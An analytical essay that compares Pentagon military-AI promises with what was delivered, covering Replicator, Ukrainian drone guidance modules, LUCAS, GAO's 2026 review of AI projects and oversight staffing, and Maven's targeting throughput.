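In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, a programme to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By August 2025, when the longer period ended, the Pentagon had received hundreds, less than half the target even if "multiple thousands" meant only 2,000.

Some people had doubts from the start. Bajak (2023) noted in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the funding was uncertain and the details vague. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told him that the department was still struggling to adopt AI from the previous breakthrough in machine learning.

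Replicator measured success by the number of systems delivered, so a drone that needs a pilot for the whole flight counted as much as one that navigates by itself. The shortfall is therefore stronger evidence about manufacturing and purchasing than about what AI models can do.

Bajak also reported that scientists, industry experts and officials largely agreed the United States would have fully autonomous lethal weapons "within the next few years". Almost three years later, Steckler found that drones still needed significant involvement from their pilots. This doesn't quite refute the forecast, because it had no specific deadline.

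### Drones that arrived quickly

The LUCAS attack drone went from contract to combat in under a year, which shows that the Pentagon can buy and use a new drone quickly. It doesn't show how often the drone hits its target. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates also doesn't need much AI, so a system built around a new model may not reach combat as quickly.

Ukraine's guidance modules are a better test of AI because they reportedly affect the mission itself, raising the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Such round figures are probably field estimates rather than results of a controlled trial. Units may also save the better drones for easier or more valuable targets, which would distort the comparison.

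The module can be worth buying even though these strikes are imprecise. Suppose a basic drone costs $500 and reaches its target 15% of the time, so each arrival costs about $3,330. If a $300 module raises the success rate to 75%, the drone costs $800 but each arrival costs about $1,070. The module would still save money unless the share of arriving drones that do useful damage fell by more than about two-thirds.

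Flying the last stretch to a target that a pilot has picked is a modest task. Steckler points out that American weapons have used automatic target recognition, terminal guidance and backup navigation for decades, and that these features have only recently become cheap and common. More ambitious uses are less developed. In January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules, called the state of drone swarming "overstated". Oleksandr Syrskyi, who commands Ukraine's forces, said in August 2025 that AI was in use almost everywhere but could make mistakes.

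American companies have also learned from the war in Ukraine, where many of their expensive systems did badly at first. Firms owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, then developed drones on the battlefield for mass production, and those drones have flown thousands of missions.

### What the Pentagon has in use and in development

On 14 October 2026 GAO published its review of how the Pentagon implements and oversees AI. The review includes ten example projects, and the several described in its summary are at very different stages.

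| Project | Stage |
|---|---|
| Finding military objects in satellite images and video, for intelligence agencies | In use |
| Target recognition on the Navy's unmanned vessels | Being introduced |
| Spotting threats in orbit, including weapons disguised as debris, for the Space Force | Being introduced |
| Agents that help Marine battalions and smaller units make decisions | In testing |
| CHAOS, which lets air and sea drones from different makers work together | In development |
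| Agents for cyber operations, with a language model as the interface | In development |
| Sensors that find and track drones, for the Army's XM30 fighting vehicle | Planned |

The one project in regular use does much the same job that Maven started in 2017. The agents, which depend most on progress in frontier models, are still in testing or development. These examples are not a random sample, and secret projects may be further along, but the order is roughly what one would expect if armed forces field AI first where people can check its output.

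The Pentagon's totals don't show a trend because they don't all count the same thing. Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022) gives an incomplete count of 685 projects. The Army, the Navy and the other defence organisations together had about 572 of them, and only about 70 of those, or 12%, had reached procurement. In 2023, Bajak reported more than 800 unclassified projects, while the 2026 total is 378 "use cases". A use case is a specific scenario in which someone uses AI. One project may have several or none, so the lower number doesn't mean that the Pentagon has less AI.

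GAO also reviewed the staff responsible for making these systems trustworthy. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the responsible AI office had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts in February. By April the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI. A council meant to share solutions between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the office was being reorganised.

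A missing evaluation matters for forecasting because it delays the evidence of reliability even if the system is good. Kane and Chaudhry similarly criticize a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, which calls for AI to be reliable and controllable but names no office to ensure it and provides no money. In May, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight without expanding its evaluation capacity to match.

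When the Pentagon publishes results, they mostly concern time saved. MeriTalk reports that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. That is a large gain if the output is as good as before, but no gain if the soldiers spend the 85 hours saved checking and correcting it.

### Which of the four dates each claim met

The seven flagship projects in Hegseth's memorandum had until July 2026 to reach a first demonstration. That is the easiest to meet of the four dates that forecasters tend to treat as one. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' progress. The table compares this result with the others.

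| System | Claim or target | Measure | Outcome | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | Algorithms in a war zone by the end of 2017 | Arrival | In use in December 2017 | First demonstration, in a real war |
| Maven Smart System with Claude | 5,000 targets a day | Targets processed | Heavy use against Iran in 2026 | Fielding |
| Replicator | Thousands of systems by August 2025 | Systems delivered | Hundreds | Fielding, on a much smaller scale than promised |
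| Ukrainian guidance modules | 70–80% of drones reach the target | Share arriving | In wide use, with low precision | Fielding, and probably some effect in war |
| LUCAS | No public deadline considered here | Time from contract to combat | Less than a year | Use in combat |
| Hegseth's seven projects | First demonstrations by July 2026 | Demonstration | Deadline missed | None announced by August 2026 |

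None of the official deadlines was for reliable performance. Maven went into regular use while it was still worse than soldiers at recognising tanks, so it is easier to predict when armies will start using a system than when they will be able to depend on it.

Compute had little to do with whether the Pentagon met its deadlines. Maven's team delivered on time with the modest models of 2017, while Replicator delivered less than planned. The clearest gain from frontier models so far is in speed, with a reported rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. The Pentagon could test whether Claude also made targeting more accurate by running Maven with and without it on the same past cases and having analysts check the targets without knowing which version produced them.
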